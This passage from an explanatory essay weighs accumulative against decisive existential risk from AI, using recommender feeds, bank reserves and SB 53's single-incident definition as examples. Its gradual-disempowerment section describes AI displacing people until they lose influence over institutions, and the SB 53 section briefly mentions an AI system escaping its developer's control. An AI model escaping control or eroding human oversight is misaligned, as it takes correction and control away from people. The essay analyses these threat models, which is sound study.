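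They also chose not to estimate the benefits of AI, so their paper doesn't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. Social media feeds can spread warnings as well as rumours, and distrust can protect people from a government that is hiding an outbreak. The nuclear risk in the paper comes mainly from rivalry between states, including an AI arms race, and not from social media. Its tentative conclusion is that AI's effect on relations between states deserves particular attention, because that effect bears on five of the six sources of existential risk it considers.

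### Comparing the two routes

The risk-factor argument replaces only the last two of the five links. It doesn't require feeds to cause national breakdown, or the breakdown to cause the catastrophe. Feeds still have to reward divisive content and change people's attitudes before they can weaken the response to a pandemic.

The probabilities in this table are invented. They cover one decade, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The fourth counts only breakdowns that would not have happened without the feeds.

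| Step | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds learn from behaviour they have shaped | 1 | 1 |
| Feeds reward divisive content | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| This changes attitudes enough to affect how countries are governed | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The change causes national breakdown in a nuclear-armed state | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The breakdown causes a global catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| **Direct route: all five steps** | **0.0008%** | **0.24%** |
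| **Risk-factor route: first three steps, then 0.2 points of added risk** | **0.016%** | **0.095%** |

The risk-factor route adds 20 times as much risk as the direct route on the sceptic's estimates, but less than the direct route on the pessimist's. The difference comes from the combined chance of the fourth and fifth steps, which the sceptic puts at 0.01% and the pessimist at 0.5%. The risk-factor route adds more risk whenever that chance is below 0.2%. This threshold would be lower for someone who doubts that distrust would make a catastrophe a fifth more likely.

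The way uncertain figures are combined also affects the estimate. Suppose someone thinks the sceptic and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. Averaging their final estimates for the direct route gives a risk of about 0.12%. Averaging their figures for each step and then multiplying gives only 0.04%, because that method treats errors at different steps as independent. If the pessimist is right about how fragile societies are, several of the sceptic's figures are probably too low, not just one.

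### Gradual disempowerment

A catastrophe could also develop without visible breakdowns such as riots or blackouts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also influence these institutions by voting or boycotting companies, but votes and boycotts have less effect if the institutions can manage without people.

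If a government got 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike would threaten most of its budget. If AI did most of the work and those taxes supplied only 5%, the government could ignore the strike. It could also use AI to replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on protesters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison only partly supports the argument, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

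The loss of control could spread between institutions. If people lost their jobs to AI, the government might support them from taxes on AI companies. That would meet their immediate needs but make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. In the worst case, people could not get food, land or energy because AI systems could outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even if most people remained comfortable.

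This argument depends on AI replacing human labour and judgement, which recommender systems do not do. A feed might change how a nurse votes, but the hospital still needs her work and the government still needs her taxes. Kulveit and colleagues list product recommendation among the few economic choices that people have already handed to machines. They also say that recommendation algorithms have made content more addictive, and they expect stronger AI to find people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently. That could make citizens slower to notice their loss of influence or organise against it, but feeds would then be a risk factor rather than the cause.

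In this account, the AI only has to be a better or cheaper choice than a person in almost every role. That takes much more ability than a ranking system needs, but it could still be below superintelligence, and the AI doesn't have to try to seize power. The process could also look like success, with a growing economy, less crime and better public services, so surveys of polarisation or trust might not detect a problem.

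### Does a catastrophe have to be decisive?

Ord, as Kasirzadeh quotes him, thinks an existential catastrophe must be a single event, "the decisive moment of human history". If so, a series of harms that slowly add up would not count as one.

Kasirzadeh and Ord disagree less than they seem to. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also ends with a triggering event and a collapse. Ord could call that collapse the catastrophe and the years of weakening before it a risk factor, a term he uses himself. His definition picks out the collapse, while Kasirzadeh wants people to pay attention to the weakening. Anyone trying to prevent the collapse needs to understand both, since guarding only against triggering events would not be enough.

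Gradual disempowerment fits Ord's requirement less well because it may involve no collapse. One could say the decisive moment was the last point at which people could have taken back control, but perhaps nobody would recognise it at the time. But in 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom already included the gradual erosion of humanity's core values among existential risks, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. His broader definition, like Ord's, concerns how much humanity permanently loses, not how quickly.

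### Recovery from past collapses

Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its population. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's societies are much more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

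The reply explains how a crisis could spread further than in the past, but not why people would be unable to recover. Connected societies can also send each other food, engineers and medicine, which an isolated society wouldn't receive. COVID-19 disrupted the whole world but didn't cause civilisation to collapse. Kasirzadeh also mentions power failures that spread through a grid, citing research on the 2003 blackouts in North America and Europe, but engineers restored power after those.

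A stronger case for permanence would have to show that a global collapse would destroy what people would need to rebuild. For example, every region might lose its power grid at once and have no working factory left to make replacement transformers. The 2040 scenario doesn't go that far, ending with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility. Grey and Segerie cite research estimating that an irrecoverable collapse is extremely unlikely.

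Societies can also get stuck in a bad arrangement without being destroyed. Trivedi and colleagues write that habits, infrastructure and network effects can make such an arrangement hard or impossible to leave. A country might keep an oppressive surveillance system for generations because its police, banks and employers depend on it. That would be terrible, but it would be existential only if it covered the world and lasted indefinitely. Kasirzadeh's reply therefore supports the possibility of a global catastrophe better than that of an existential one.

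### What the absence of collapse shows

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The model describes four ways humanity might survive AI. In one, technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. Vredenburgh answers that such a limit would not remove accumulative risk, which she calls aggregative risk, because weaker systems could still make societies fragile if institutions came to depend on them without suitable safeguards.

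Her main example is a financial crisis, which can happen without any single bank planning it. Suppose five banks lend to one another in emergencies. If each has reserves of 10, together they can cover a loss of 12 and have 38 left. With 5 each, they can still cover it and have 13 left. With only 2 each, they have 10 in total and can't. As reserves fall from 10 to 5, nobody sees a bank fail, although the system is becoming much weaker.

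Society's survival so far may therefore prove little. For example, one society might have a constant 0.001% chance of collapse each year, while another's chance starts at 0.001% but doubles every year. The second has about a 99% chance of surviving its first ten years, but only a 71% chance of surviving the next five. Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to live in either society should still think, after ten years without a collapse, that there is a 49.7% chance they live in the second.

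Ten quiet years are almost equally likely in both societies, so by the same calculation they aren't evidence for the accumulative hypothesis either. If they can't count against the hypothesis, its supporters need some other observation that could.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges the objection that accumulating risks may be too complex to predict, but replies that the complexity is realistic and recommends monitoring and computer simulation. Her hypothesis is still hard to test. She doesn't specify how long the weakening takes or where the critical threshold lies, and she allows for partial recoveries, so a few years of improvement would not refute it. Simulations would help make the hypothesis precise, but modellers have to choose how strongly harms reinforce one another, as they do in the tipping-point models described earlier.

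The premise that societies lose their ability to correct themselves is easier to test than the final collapse. Researchers could compare how towns recover from similar storms or power cuts over several decades, recording how soon shops and hospitals reopen, how many residents follow official advice, and whether neighbouring authorities share equipment. The premise would gain support if recovery slowed as towns came to depend on AI and other changes didn't explain it. Faster recovery would count against it, at least for shocks of that size.

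Vredenburgh suggests learning from the stress tests that central banks use to calculate whether a bank could survive a sudden loss. A test for society would be much harder to design, because nobody knows how much public trust a country needs to get through a disputed election during a blackout, whereas regulators know how much cash a bank should hold.

Her argument also matters for people who expect a serious AI accident to persuade governments to ban dangerous systems. An accident might do this with decisive risk, if it came early enough and was not itself the catastrophe. It is less likely to do so with accumulated fragility, because a weakening system may absorb every early shock and give no warning.

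### Laws that count single incidents

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. This definition suits an AI-assisted attack or a system that escapes its developer's control, where investigators can establish what happened, when, and which model was involved. The definition excludes harm that builds up over thousands of events, even if the total is far larger.

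A law that applies only when one incident kills more than 100 people would not cover an AI product that contributes to 5,000 separate deaths. Nor would it cover a feed that makes people distrust vaccines for ten years before an epidemic. The epidemic may kill millions, but the feed didn't start it, and the feed's harm can't be traced to a single incident. In the 2040 scenario, the law could cover the cyberattack on the power grids, but not the years of job losses and growing distrust that made the attack so destructive.

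A similar problem arises without a legal threshold. Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle, which roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Suppose a regulator blocks any product that adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If 1,000 products each add 0.001 percentage points, the regulator approves them all, and together they add one percentage point. Judging the products together would call for caution, but the principle doesn't specify whether to judge them together or one at a time. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the wider view, given how they have dealt with climate change.

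Kasirzadeh proposes separate arrangements for the two kinds of risk. Central bodies would oversee the development of the most advanced AI, much as international agreements limit nuclear weapons. Regulators in separate fields, such as finance and health, would watch for smaller harms and share their data to reveal the overall pattern. Her paper leaves to later research the question of how to decide when the combined harms have become dangerous.

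A law can cover gradual harm. For example, the duty to assess systemic risks in the EU's Digital Services Act does not depend on a single disastrous event. But such a broad duty is harder to enforce than a rule about one incident. If trust in government falls by 5 points over ten years, a regulator has to separate the effect of a platform's ranking from the effects of recessions, scandals and other events in those years.
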